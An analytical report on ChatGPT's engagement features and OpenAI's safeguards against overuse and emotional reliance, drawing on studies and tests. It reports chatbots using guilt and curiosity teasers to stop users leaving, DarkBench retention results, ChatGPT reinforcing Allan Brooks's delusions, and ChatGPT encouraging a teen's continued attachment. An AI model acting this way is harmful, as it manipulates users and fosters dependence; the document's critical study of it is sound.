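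OpenAI said at launch that Pulse would help people make progress "so you can get back to your life." Android Authority reported that Pulse updated only once a day and that OpenAI had deliberately avoided an endless feed. But each card disappeared after a day unless someone saved or responded to it, which gave people a reason to check every morning. Pulse therefore limited time spent while encouraging daily visits, which fits what OpenAI says it does and doesn't optimize for.

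Users could turn Pulse off by stopping ChatGPT from using memories in its suggestions, or hide it from new chats. These controls may have been missing or hard to find at first. Vaughn wrote in a complaint on OpenAI's forum, *"PULSE" Please Remove/ disable this feature on mobile*, that the company's AI support agent had said there was no way to opt out.

On 17 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire Pulse in 14 days. The feature was still limited to Pro subscribers, though OpenAI had planned to extend it to Plus. OpenAI explained that it had seen "strong engagement with tasks" after adding them to Pulse, and took this as evidence that people valued a dedicated place for them. It likewise treats return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

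Scheduled tasks replaced Pulse. They had launched in January 2025, letting paying subscribers ask ChatGPT to do something at a set time and notify them by email or phone (Fortune, 2025). Since June 2026, tasks can also monitor the web or connected apps and alert the user only when there is something worth reporting. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* gives the example of a task that checks Gmail every hour for delivered packages. Someone who used to check their inbox six times a day might now get a single alert, which saves them time even if it adds a visit to ChatGPT.

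Free users gained tasks in August 2026. They can have three active at once, each running no more than once a day, so a user could receive 21 notifications a week. According to Zapier, ChatGPT sends task notifications by both push and email by default. Users can turn off either or both in the settings, and can pause or delete any task. ChatGPT may also pause a task if the user ignores it for long enough. Pausing ignored tasks saves OpenAI computing, but a company trying to maximize return visits might have kept sending the notifications.

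People who miss Pulse can recreate it as a task. *What has ChatGPT Pulse done to help you?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, includes a prompt for doing this, attributed to Justin Bleuel of the ChatGPT team. Its instructions are to provide four to six items each morning, including one the user probably wouldn't have thought to ask about, and to focus on helping the user make progress, "not keeping me scrolling." Users can rewrite these instructions, which gives them more control than Pulse did.

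Dots, the agents OpenAI introduced in September 2026, can also start a conversation. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes them as colorful, fuzzy characters that people can name, and reports that they can monitor ongoing work and suggest or complete the next step. Since 28 October, Pro subscribers in the United States have been able to connect their dot to their phone's messaging app. The dot then texts them, unprompted, with updates it judges relevant. These texts arrive among messages from friends and family, so they may be harder to ignore than app notifications.

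| Feature | What triggers it | Who gets it | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse (retired) | Overnight research based on the user's history | Pro | Turn off memories in suggestions |
| Scheduled tasks | A set time, or a change the user asked ChatGPT to watch for | All plans, with different limits | Delete the task or turn off notifications |
| Texts from a dot | News that the dot judges relevant | Pro in the US, as a beta test | Off until the user sets it up |

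OpenAI has also added personalized suggestions to the ChatGPT homepage for some paying users. These appear only after a person opens the app, so they are more likely to lengthen a visit than to start one.

### Closing offers and follow-up questions

ChatGPT often ends an answer with a question or an offer to do more, such as turning a recipe into a shopping list. Critics call these offers engagement bait because each one invites another message. OpenAI's staff similarly complained that version HH of GPT-4o did too much to keep conversations going.

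In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to ask questions that help it tailor its answers, "not merely to keep the conversation going." If a user says goodbye, the model should say goodbye too. In one example marked as a violation, the model asks a departing user whether they need anything else. In voice conversations, the model should usually answer a clear question without adding one of its own. OpenAI criticizes a sample answer about how similar humans and chimpanzees are because it ends by asking what the user likes best about chimpanzees.

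The model also must not end a conversation too early. If a user says thank you without saying goodbye, OpenAI approves of asking whether they need anything else and marks "Talk to you later!" as a violation. Several other approved answers end with an invitation to continue. An explanation of the causes of the First World War closes with an offer to go deeper, and one about planetary orbits asks what else in astronomy the user has been wondering about. A model trained on these examples would learn to stop when someone says goodbye, but also that ending an answer with an offer is acceptable.

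Users can override the rule on follow-up questions, for instance with a standing instruction to stop once ChatGPT has answered.

OpenAI has twice announced that it was reducing this behavior. On 16 March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use less "teaser-style phrasing," such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". On 5 May it said that GPT-5.5 Instant, the new default model, asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. The changes are good evidence that OpenAI considered the behavior a fault. OpenAI did not say how common the phrases had been, how much they declined or how the length of conversations changed.

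OpenAI has also introduced new ways to invite users to continue. GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT in October 2026, can put buttons and diagrams in its answers. *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* (Wheatley, 2026) describes an OpenAI demonstration in which an answer about building a bicycle included a button for learning more about its parts. Also in October, OpenAI began testing a Codex feature that drafts the user's next message. It is on by default for Pro subscribers in the test, who can press Tab to accept the draft but must still send it themselves.

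Other changes reduce the need for extra messages. GPT-6 can start answering and then add more findings without another prompt. Since January 2026, people have been able to tap a highlighted name or idea to see key facts about it instead of asking a follow-up question.

### How much an offer can lengthen a chat

Suppose every answer ends with an offer, and users accept a fixed share of them. Each acceptance produces another answer with another offer, so the average number of answers to each original question is:

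answers per question = 1 ÷ (1 − acceptance rate)

Ten questions lead to about 11 answers if people accept one offer in ten, 12.5 if they accept one in five, and 20 if they accept half. A modest acceptance rate could therefore noticeably increase ChatGPT's message count.

The formula overstates the effect of the offers if some people would have asked for more anyway. OpenAI could measure the real effect with an A/B test that removes the closing offers from one group's answers. The test would need to compare how many people solved their problem as well as how many messages they sent, because a useful offer can increase both.

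If human judges prefer answers that sound eager to help, a model may learn to end with an offer even when it has nothing useful to propose. This can happen without any decision to increase use. Training on approval does not always have this effect, though. Meta's assistant asked fewer follow-up questions after training on heart reactions.

### Tests of retention tactics

*DarkBench* (2025), by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, tests chatbots for six kinds of manipulative behavior, including user retention. The researchers wrote 660 prompts and gave them to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. AI graders checked the answers. On average, the models showed the behavior being tested in 48 percent of cases. Meta's Llama 3 70B did so on 97 percent of the user-retention prompts.

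*DarkBench* defines user retention as trying to create a sense of friendship with the user, especially in ways that are untrue or inappropriate for a chatbot, so a plain offer to make a shopping list would not count. The researchers tested GPT-4o and other OpenAI models directly, not through the ChatGPT app, and OpenAI has since removed them from ChatGPT. The researchers wrote prompts to draw out the behavior, so the percentages don't show how common it is in everyday conversations or whether it makes people stay longer.

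*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured whether people stay longer. It also examined 1,200 replies by six companion apps, including Replika, Chai and Character.AI, to users' goodbyes. More than a third of the replies used emotional tactics to delay the user's departure. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving, while others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a new selfie of the character.

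In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, some participants received a manipulative reply when they tried to leave a chat. The most effective tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with a neutral farewell. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the wording was needy or coercive.

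ChatGPT was not among the six apps, and its rule about goodbyes forbids even much milder behavior. The experiments still support part of OpenAI's case for preferring return visits to time spent, since a tactic can prolong one conversation but discourage people from starting another. The results are less reassuring about gentler tactics, because curiosity kept people talking, and the teasers that OpenAI reduced in March 2026 also work by arousing curiosity.

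### Voice, group chats and the yearly recap

Since November 2025, people have been able to speak to ChatGPT inside an ordinary chat, without switching to a separate mode. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Live-1, a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time, which makes interruptions feel more natural. Free users get a smaller version. Subscribers to the Plus plan can use GPT-Live-1 for up to three hours a day, and those on the $200 Pro plan have no limit.

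Only the user can start a voice conversation, but it can continue in the background while they use other apps. In August, OpenAI added a check that asks whether the user is still there when a background conversation seems inactive, and ends the session if nobody answers. Users can also turn background conversations off. The check reduces recorded time in ChatGPT, though OpenAI gains little from a silent session and may save on computing by ending it.

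Group chats could have brought people back to ChatGPT, since a message from a friend is a strong reason to open an app. OpenAI began testing them in New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in November 2025. They let users invite others into a conversation with ChatGPT, for example to plan a trip. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI stopped people from creating or joining new group chats, although existing ones continued to work for the time being. It gave no reason. OpenAI would have had a strong incentive to keep the feature if it had greatly increased use, so the decision suggests that few people wanted it or that OpenAI had other priorities.

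The yearly recap, Your Year with ChatGPT, came out on 22 December 2025 in six countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It summarized each person's main topics and gave statistics on their use. The recap was optional, and people needed memory turned on and a minimum level of activity to see the full version.

In *Ask Anything*, an essay about ChatGPT's yearly recap, a user reports that the recap ranked them in the top 0.1 percent by activity, gave them a joke award and labeled them a "Strategist." Ranking people by activity can make heavy use feel like an achievement, and a funny award gives users something to share. But the recap takes only a few minutes a year, so it is unlikely to change many habits.

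OpenAI may or may not repeat the recap in 2026. In early December, TGRT Haber's *CHATGPT özeti için Spotify Wrapped promptu girerek 2026 yılına göz atın* (2026) described how people could make their own recap with a prompt.

Since September 2026, OpenAI has let some users play the game Snake while ChatGPT generates an image. This keeps them in the app while they wait, and OpenAI is also testing ads during that wait.

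### Agents that finish the job alone

Agents are OpenAI's best evidence against the claim that it wants people to spend as long as possible in ChatGPT. ChatGPT Work, launched in July 2026, can research a question, use connected apps and produce a finished document. Since August, Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to let it sign in to some websites. OpenAI suggests having it book an appointment at a motor vehicle office or find a utility plan for a new apartment, and stepping away while it works.

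Suppose someone would need 40 minutes and 20 messages to choose a utility plan with an ordinary chatbot. With an agent, they might send only two messages, spending two minutes describing what they want and one minute approving the result. A company paid for attention would lose from this change, but OpenAI can gain because the job uses up part of the subscriber's allowance and people who run out can buy credits.

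OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) that AI "should give people more time for what matters to them." Agents are consistent with that aim, but OpenAI still has an incentive to encourage habitual use. It earns more if people delegate more jobs, and an agent that asks for approval or reports its progress can bring someone back several times a day. OpenAI also excluded dots from eligible subscribers' usage limits for the first month, which gave people time to try them and start relying on them before the usage counted.

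### Would the user have wanted the prompt?

One way to tell whether a notification or offer helps people or just gets them to use ChatGPT more is to ask them later whether they would have wanted it. Someone who asks ChatGPT to watch for an open passport appointment and gets an alert will almost certainly say yes a week later, because the alert did what they had asked for, even though it added a visit.

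Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. ChatGPT says eight minutes, then offers to reveal the mistake that makes eggs hard to peel. The person accepts and is told to put the egg in ice water. Asked the next day, they may be glad to have the tip but wish ChatGPT had included it in the first answer. An offer to adapt a recipe for eight guests is different, because the person may not need that, and including every possible version would make the answer worse.

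Acceptance rates don't show whether people welcomed an offer of more information or would rather have had the information at once. Suppose ChatGPT makes 1,000 offers and people accept 200. If 120 of those people later say they would rather have had the information at once, only 80 of the offers, or 8 percent, were clearly welcome. A team looking only at acceptance would see a success rate of 20 percent.

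Continued use is a better measure than a single click, and OpenAI already uses it to rank plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other services. Since August 2026, the company has given priority to plugins that people keep using after installing them. But people may also keep using something out of habit.

Asking people later can detect regret, but it has a related weakness, because someone who has become dependent on ChatGPT may sincerely say they wanted every message. A lonely person might be grateful for a text from their dot each evening, even if those conversations were replacing calls to friends.

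## Safeguards against overuse and emotional reliance

Someone who depends on ChatGPT may welcome every message from it, so OpenAI can't detect unhealthy use just by asking people whether they are satisfied. Since August 2025, the company has added safeguards that respond to other signs, such as a very long chat, a message suggesting delusion or attachment, or the user's likely age.

| Safeguard | Start | How it works | What it could cost in use |
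|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | August 2025 | A pop-up appears during a long chat | Shorter sessions |
| Parental controls | September 2025 | Parents can block certain hours and receive alerts | No use during blocked hours |
| Routing | By October 2025 | A safer model takes over a sensitive chat | Some people may dislike the new tone and leave |
| Training against emotional reliance | October 2025 | The model encourages contact with other people | Fewer chats for company |
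| Expert council | Autumn 2025 | Outside specialists advise OpenAI | Nothing, unless OpenAI follows unwelcome advice |
| Age prediction | January 2026 | Software estimates whether a user is under 18 | Fewer features and no ads for minors |
| ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Stricter settings apply to users aged 13 to 17 | Less use for homework and companionship |

### Break reminders

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI introduced a reminder for people who have been chatting for a while, with the question "is this a good time for a break?" Its two buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful," and neither is labeled as a way to end the chat. OpenAI can learn from a click on the second button that someone liked the reminder, but not whether they stopped chatting.

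OpenAI has published no evidence that reminders shorten sessions. An A/B test could settle the question.

Reminders may also be too rare to matter much. In Common Sense Media's October 2026 assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts, although teenagers are supposed to get them more often than adults. Both appeared in conversations of more than 150 messages, which took about an hour and a half. Testers who spread nearly 400 prompts across separate chats in three-hour sessions saw none. Reminders therefore seem to depend on the length of a single chat, not the time a person spends in the app. If the software counts messages, Ben, the hypothetical user who sends 60 over three hours every Sunday, would never see a reminder.

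Even an effective reminder would do little to reduce the number of daily active users, the measure OpenAI cares about. A person who cuts their evening chats from three hours to 90 minutes halves their time spent but still counts as active every day. If they pay a flat subscription, OpenAI also saves on computing.

### Routing and training

Routing changes the answers only in conversations that seem risky. For example, someone who had chosen GPT-4o could get a safer model's answer to a message about a delusion, while other GPT-4o users noticed nothing. Little use is lost this way, but the safeguard relies on software recognizing the risk.

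Detecting harmful conversations may not be the hardest part of protecting users. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analyzed more than a million words of chats between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. ChatGPT had persuaded Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. When Brooks reported the experience, OpenAI's support staff explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him.

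OpenAI also trains the default model to respond better to emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how staff write a detailed guide to good and bad answers, have clinicians review it, train the model on it and measure the results. The guide on emotional reliance covers signs that someone is exclusively attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

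In one sample exchange, a user says they prefer talking to AIs over real people. ChatGPT replies that it is there to add to the good things people offer, not replace them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. A counselor might ask the same question, but it also invites the user to send another message.

### How many people are at risk

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the percentage of ChatGPT users who showed possible signs of serious problems in a given week. The table converts these percentages into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time and its 1.2 billion now.

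| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, October 2025 | People, December 2026, if the share is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The groups overlap, so adding the rows would count some people twice. The last column is only a rough guide, because OpenAI has since replaced its models several times.

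OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of such rare events. If 1,500 of a million users were heavily attached to ChatGPT, a detector that caught 90 percent of them would find 1,350. If it also wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other users, it would add about 1,000 people, and the estimate would be 0.23 percent instead of the true 0.15 percent. A detector that missed more people could instead make the estimate too low.

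Clinicians told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5 to 15 percent of people are prone to delusional thinking. But that range covers people who could be vulnerable, while OpenAI counted those who showed signs in one week. If many of the people counted are new each week, far more than 1.2 million would have shown heightened attachment over a year.

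OpenAI reported large improvements in how ChatGPT answers such people. It compared an updated GPT-5 with the 15 August version in real use and on an automated test of difficult conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared the updated model's answers with GPT-4o's.

| Topic | Cut in flawed answers in real use | Clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o | Test score, August model | Test score, updated model |
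|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% fewer undesired answers | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% fewer | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% fewer | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI counted an answer as flawed if it did not fully comply with the company's own guide. The clinicians' comparison partly checks that standard, but they worked with OpenAI and agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI did not give the starting rates in real use, so an 80 percent cut could mean a fall from 50 flawed answers per hundred to 10, or from 5 to 1.

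These figures also measure how ChatGPT answers, not how much people rely on it. Someone could spend four hours a night talking to ChatGPT even if it answered well every time.

### Results since October 2025

OpenAI built its standard test of emotional reliance from cases that earlier models had handled badly. Its scores can show whether a new model is better than the last one, but not how often ChatGPT fails in everyday use.

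The results have been mixed. GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than its predecessors in November 2025, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's October safety reports, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), have sections on mental health tests but none specifically on emotional reliance, which makes progress on it harder to track between models.

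The newer mental health tests with simulated users suit emotional reliance better than single questions do, because attachment builds up over many messages.

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, so the heaviest users could be the least protected. That October, it reported more than 95 percent reliability on a new set of long, difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide.

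Outside testers were less satisfied. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists had found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o but still weak in long conversations. In November 2025, they published a wider assessment of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Common Sense Media, 2025) concluded that all four were unsafe for supporting teenagers' mental health, despite improvements in how they handled explicit talk of suicide. It says performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations, and criticizes the chatbots for ending answers with questions that kept teenagers talking instead of directing them to human care.

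### Safeguards for teenagers

OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link their account to their teenager's and set Quiet Hours, during which the app shuts down. This is the only safeguard that stops use outright. Common Sense Media found that a teenager could get around Quiet Hours by changing their device's time zone. Teenagers can also unlink their accounts at any time.

OpenAI's software predicts users' ages to place them in the right version of ChatGPT, based on signals such as how old the account is, when they use it and what they talk about. Adults it mistakes for minors can verify their age through an outside service. OpenAI gives up some revenue when it identifies a minor, because it does not show ads to minors.

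ChatGPT for Teens is a set of stricter settings, not a separate model. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that the settings bar ChatGPT from using romantic language or terms of endearment and instruct it more strongly not to suggest that it has feelings. The settings also remind users that they are talking to an AI and add Study Hours, a daily period when new chats start in a tutoring mode.

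These changes address emotional overreliance. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it a "really common thing" among young people. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Axios that without a safe space, teenagers would turn to a less safe model. Her argument is reasonable, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to keep the teen version appealing.

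### What Common Sense Media found

On 7 October 2026, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it. Its testers had run more than 4,000 prompts on accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17, about half before the teen version launched and half after. They also tried accounts registered to 19-year-olds.

Some protections worked. ChatGPT generally refused to give instructions for self-harm or to take part in romantic or sexual role-play. To test how it responded to a crisis, three psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that warranted a referral to a hotline, a professional or another medical resource.

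| Share of answers that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave any of the three resources | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The testers ran the two rounds weeks apart, so changes to the model may explain some of the differences. Either way, ChatGPT gave none of the three resources in about a quarter of the cases that called for one.

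In the same crisis conversations, the share of answers ending with a question fell from 28 to 2 percent. This did not fully address the group's complaint from a year earlier. Many of the lost questions had been safety checks, such as whether the teenager felt faint, and ChatGPT still closed with offers to keep helping. The testers would have preferred that it keep the safety checks and drop the offers.

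The testers found little change in how ChatGPT handled emotional reliance. They ran 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. When a tester mentioned that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, ChatGPT took the concern seriously but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It had given the same answer before the launch. When a tester asked to talk all night, ChatGPT agreed and noted that sleep is important. ChatGPT regularly suggested talking to a trusted adult when another person posed the risk, but rarely when the risk was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

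Well into one conversation about hearing voices and not sleeping, ChatGPT asked the tester to choose between two responses. OpenAI has trained models on such choices, and by default it can also use teenagers' chats for training. Feedback from someone in a crisis could therefore influence later answers, unless OpenAI filters it out.

OpenAI disputed the findings. It told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that the testing did not accurately reflect how the safeguards work in practice. The two sides disagree on several specific points:

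- **Parental alerts.** More than a dozen new accounts produced no alert, even after up to an hour of explicit talk about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. OpenAI said linking accounts takes several hours and that much of the testing came too early. Common Sense Media checked and found that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours, the time OpenAI had told it was needed.
- **Age prediction.** The accounts registered to 19-year-olds never switched to the teen version during seven days of testing, even when testers said they were 13. OpenAI said a prediction can take up to two weeks, so the test may have been too short. But a teenager could be without the full protections for those two weeks.
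- **Crisis referrals.** OpenAI said its larger dataset showed that ChatGPT displayed hotlines to under-18s more often during the test period. Both results could be true, because total displays rise if more teenagers raise the subject, whereas Common Sense Media repeated the same prompts.
- **Study Hours.** A teenager can leave the tutoring mode by deleting a short tag from a message. OpenAI said it had intended this flexibility after consulting education experts and teenagers.

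Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), so it has little obvious reason to be harsh on OpenAI. But it set its own standards for failure, such as a 95 percent threshold for crisis referrals, and did not calculate how consistently its reviewers scored answers.

### The October 2025 relaxation

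OpenAI tightened its restrictions on ChatGPT in August 2025, and some users complained that it had become cold. In mid-October, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax the restrictions. Users would be able to choose a friendlier personality, and verified adults could have erotic conversations from December. OpenAI published its evidence of improvement about two weeks after the announcement.

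The plan for erotica would have reversed OpenAI's 2021 ban on developers using its models for adult content. Replika, a companion app that used OpenAI's technology, had alarmed staff. After Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users said they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety. Altman defended the plan by saying OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

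OpenAI said it would ask its new expert council how erotica might affect users' wellbeing. Its advisers warned that sexual conversations could create unhealthy attachments, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). One said the feature risked turning ChatGPT into a "sexy suicide coach."

OpenAI twice postponed the launch of ChatGPT's adult content option and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. Engineers had struggled to keep illegal scenarios out of the output, and the age prediction software misclassified about one user in ten. If that rate applied to teenagers, OpenAI would treat 100,000 of every million as adults. Some investors also saw a "relatively small upside" compared with the damage the feature could do to OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI said it would first study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional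 attachment. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a feature that would probably have led some people to use ChatGPT more. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI puts concern about attachment ahead of growth, because the feature was hard to build, legally risky and not expected to earn much. OpenAI also went ahead with the rest of the relaxation and made its next models warmer.

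### Do the safeguards limit use?

The best evidence that safety measures reduced use comes from inside OpenAI. Sarah Friar told investors that time spent had fallen slightly after the restrictions of August 2025, and Nick Turley complained in October that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. Neither statement isolates the effect of a particular safeguard, because OpenAI also replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August.

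Some safeguards probably do little to make ChatGPT less appealing to users. In 2026 OpenAI tested "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognize a risk that only becomes clear over time. OpenAI found that in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them.

Losing every user OpenAI considers heavily attached would reduce its daily users by much less than the growth it was aiming for. In the earlier example with 400 million daily users, the count would have fallen by at most 0.3 percent if all 1.2 million heavily attached people had quit, while the October 2025 goal was 5 percent growth.

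A safeguard costs OpenAI more when it changes ChatGPT for everyone. Training the model to be less flattering may protect a small group of people but make it less appealing to millions who were never at risk. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to prefer measures such as routing, which affect few conversations, over a less flattering default tone. That preference can also be good for users, since most of them don't need the extra caution.

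### Good faith and growth targets

OpenAI's defenders can point out that it chose to publish unflattering estimates of how many users were in distress, train its models to send people back to their friends and families, and report some results that got worse. A company interested only in use would have had little reason to do these things, though lawsuits and public criticism also gave OpenAI reasons to do them.

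Critics reply that OpenAI protects people only where it costs little. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teen version proves the company can switch off harmful features and chooses not to do so for adults. Many adults would reasonably object to being treated like 13-year-olds, but OpenAI could offer them the teen version's more frequent break reminders, or a setting that stops ChatGPT from suggesting it has feelings, as options.

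The more serious objection is that OpenAI can add safeguards while pursuing a target that works against them. In October 2025 it reported an 80 percent cut in flawed answers about emotional reliance while its staff were working to increase daily users. The safeguards changed what ChatGPT told emotionally attached users, but as far as is publicly known, those users' daily visits still counted toward the target.

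OpenAI could remove that conflict without abandoning growth. It already uses software to estimate how many people show signs of heightened attachment, so it could exclude their visits from the daily count that managers try to raise. Growth teams would then gain nothing from bringing those people back.

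## Whether heavier use is good for users

If using ChatGPT more always left people better off, users would gain whenever OpenAI found a way to increase use. Researchers have tested parts of that premise since 2025, mostly by comparing heavy users with light ones, or one kind of chatbot with another. Few have tested it directly by randomly changing how much people use ChatGPT.

### What people gain from ChatGPT

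People mostly use ChatGPT for practical things. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of about 1.1 million conversations by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, found that practical guidance accounted for 28.8 percent of use, looking for information for 24.4 percent and writing for 23.9 percent. Only 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. These figures are cited in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

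These figures show what people ask for but don't measure whether the answers help them. A closer measure of that benefit is how much people say they would have to be paid to give up chatbots. *What is Generative AI Worth?* explains that these amounts measure what people gain beyond the price, because anyone who gives up a product also stops paying for it. The average amount rose 27 percent between July 2025 and March 2026, bringing the total for about 115 million American adults to roughly $172 billion a year.

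The total is large, but the typical user contributes little to it. The method also measures the value of having a chatbot at all, not of using it more. Someone might get nearly all the benefit from their first ten minutes a day and almost none from the next fifty. Someone dependent on a chatbot might also demand a high price to give it up.

Chatbots designed to improve people's lives can do so. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial of a well-being app among university students. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the control group, by about a third of a standard deviation, and their loneliness fell faster over the semester. They used the app 3.5 days a week on average, although the researchers had asked for only two. The researchers suspect it worked partly by encouraging students to interact with other people, for example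 by thanking them. Frequent use and real benefit can go together, but ChatGPT is a general assistant rather than a well-being app.

### The heaviest users

In early 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT and emotional well-being. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling someone by a pet name. It compared the heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation, with randomly chosen users of the same feature.

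Every sign was more common in heavy users' conversations, and some were more than twice as common. But most heavy users rarely showed any given sign. The signs were concentrated in about a tenth of them, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would almost completely hide this group.

The team also surveyed 4,076 users in November 2024, of whom 1,743 were heavy users. Heavy users were slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking to someone face to face, though only a minority of either group held these views. People chose whether to answer the survey, so the results may not represent all users.

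Phang and colleagues tracked heavy users over a period of months. Most showed no change or fewer emotional signs, while a small group showed more. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in those people's lives had caused the increase.

### The four-week trial

In the second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 completed the trial. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), non-personal topics (such as how history shaped technology) or topics of their own choice.

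On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but socialized slightly less with other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

The table gives the trial's regression coefficients, adjusted for participants' starting scores. A positive number means a higher final score, and a dash means the researchers reported no significant difference.

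| Comparison | Loneliness | Socializing | Emotional dependence | Problematic use | Randomly assigned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice vs text | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 | Yes |
| Engaging voice vs text | −0.03 | – | −0.11 | −0.04 | Yes |
| Personal topics vs own choice | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 | Yes |
| More time per day | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 | No |

Emotional dependence here means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it. Problematic use means compulsive use that damages other parts of a person's life.

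Critics of OpenAI usually cite the last row, the only one in which participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum. Loneliness may therefore have led some of them to use ChatGPT more, rather than heavier use making them lonelier. Phang and colleagues found some sign of this in the same trial. People who socialized less at the start later used ChatGPT slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09. Longer use was also associated with a larger fall in socializing, with a correlation of −0.22, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation between people.

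Adjusting for starting scores removes only some of the problem. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, even if the chatbot had no effect on their loneliness.

The trial provides evidence that design affects time spent. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, though the same exchange may take longer aloud. This makes the results for voice harder to interpret, because the researchers compared people at equal levels of use. The voice had influenced how long people talked, so that comparison is no longer fully randomized. Among people who talked the longest, the apparent advantages of voice shrank or disappeared.

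Few participants were heavy users by ordinary standards. The average was 5.3 minutes a day and the highest was just under 28, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who talks to ChatGPT for four hours a night.

### What happens when people stop

Zhao and colleagues came closer to a direct test in the summer of 2026. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had messaged ChatGPT from other devices.

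Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped for two weeks, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. This group also saw more people in person and felt more supported. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered a final survey.

The break did not significantly improve participants' emotional state or broader well-being. It did not change how many hours they worked either, but the researchers didn't measure how much participants got done in those hours, which losing ChatGPT might have harmed most.

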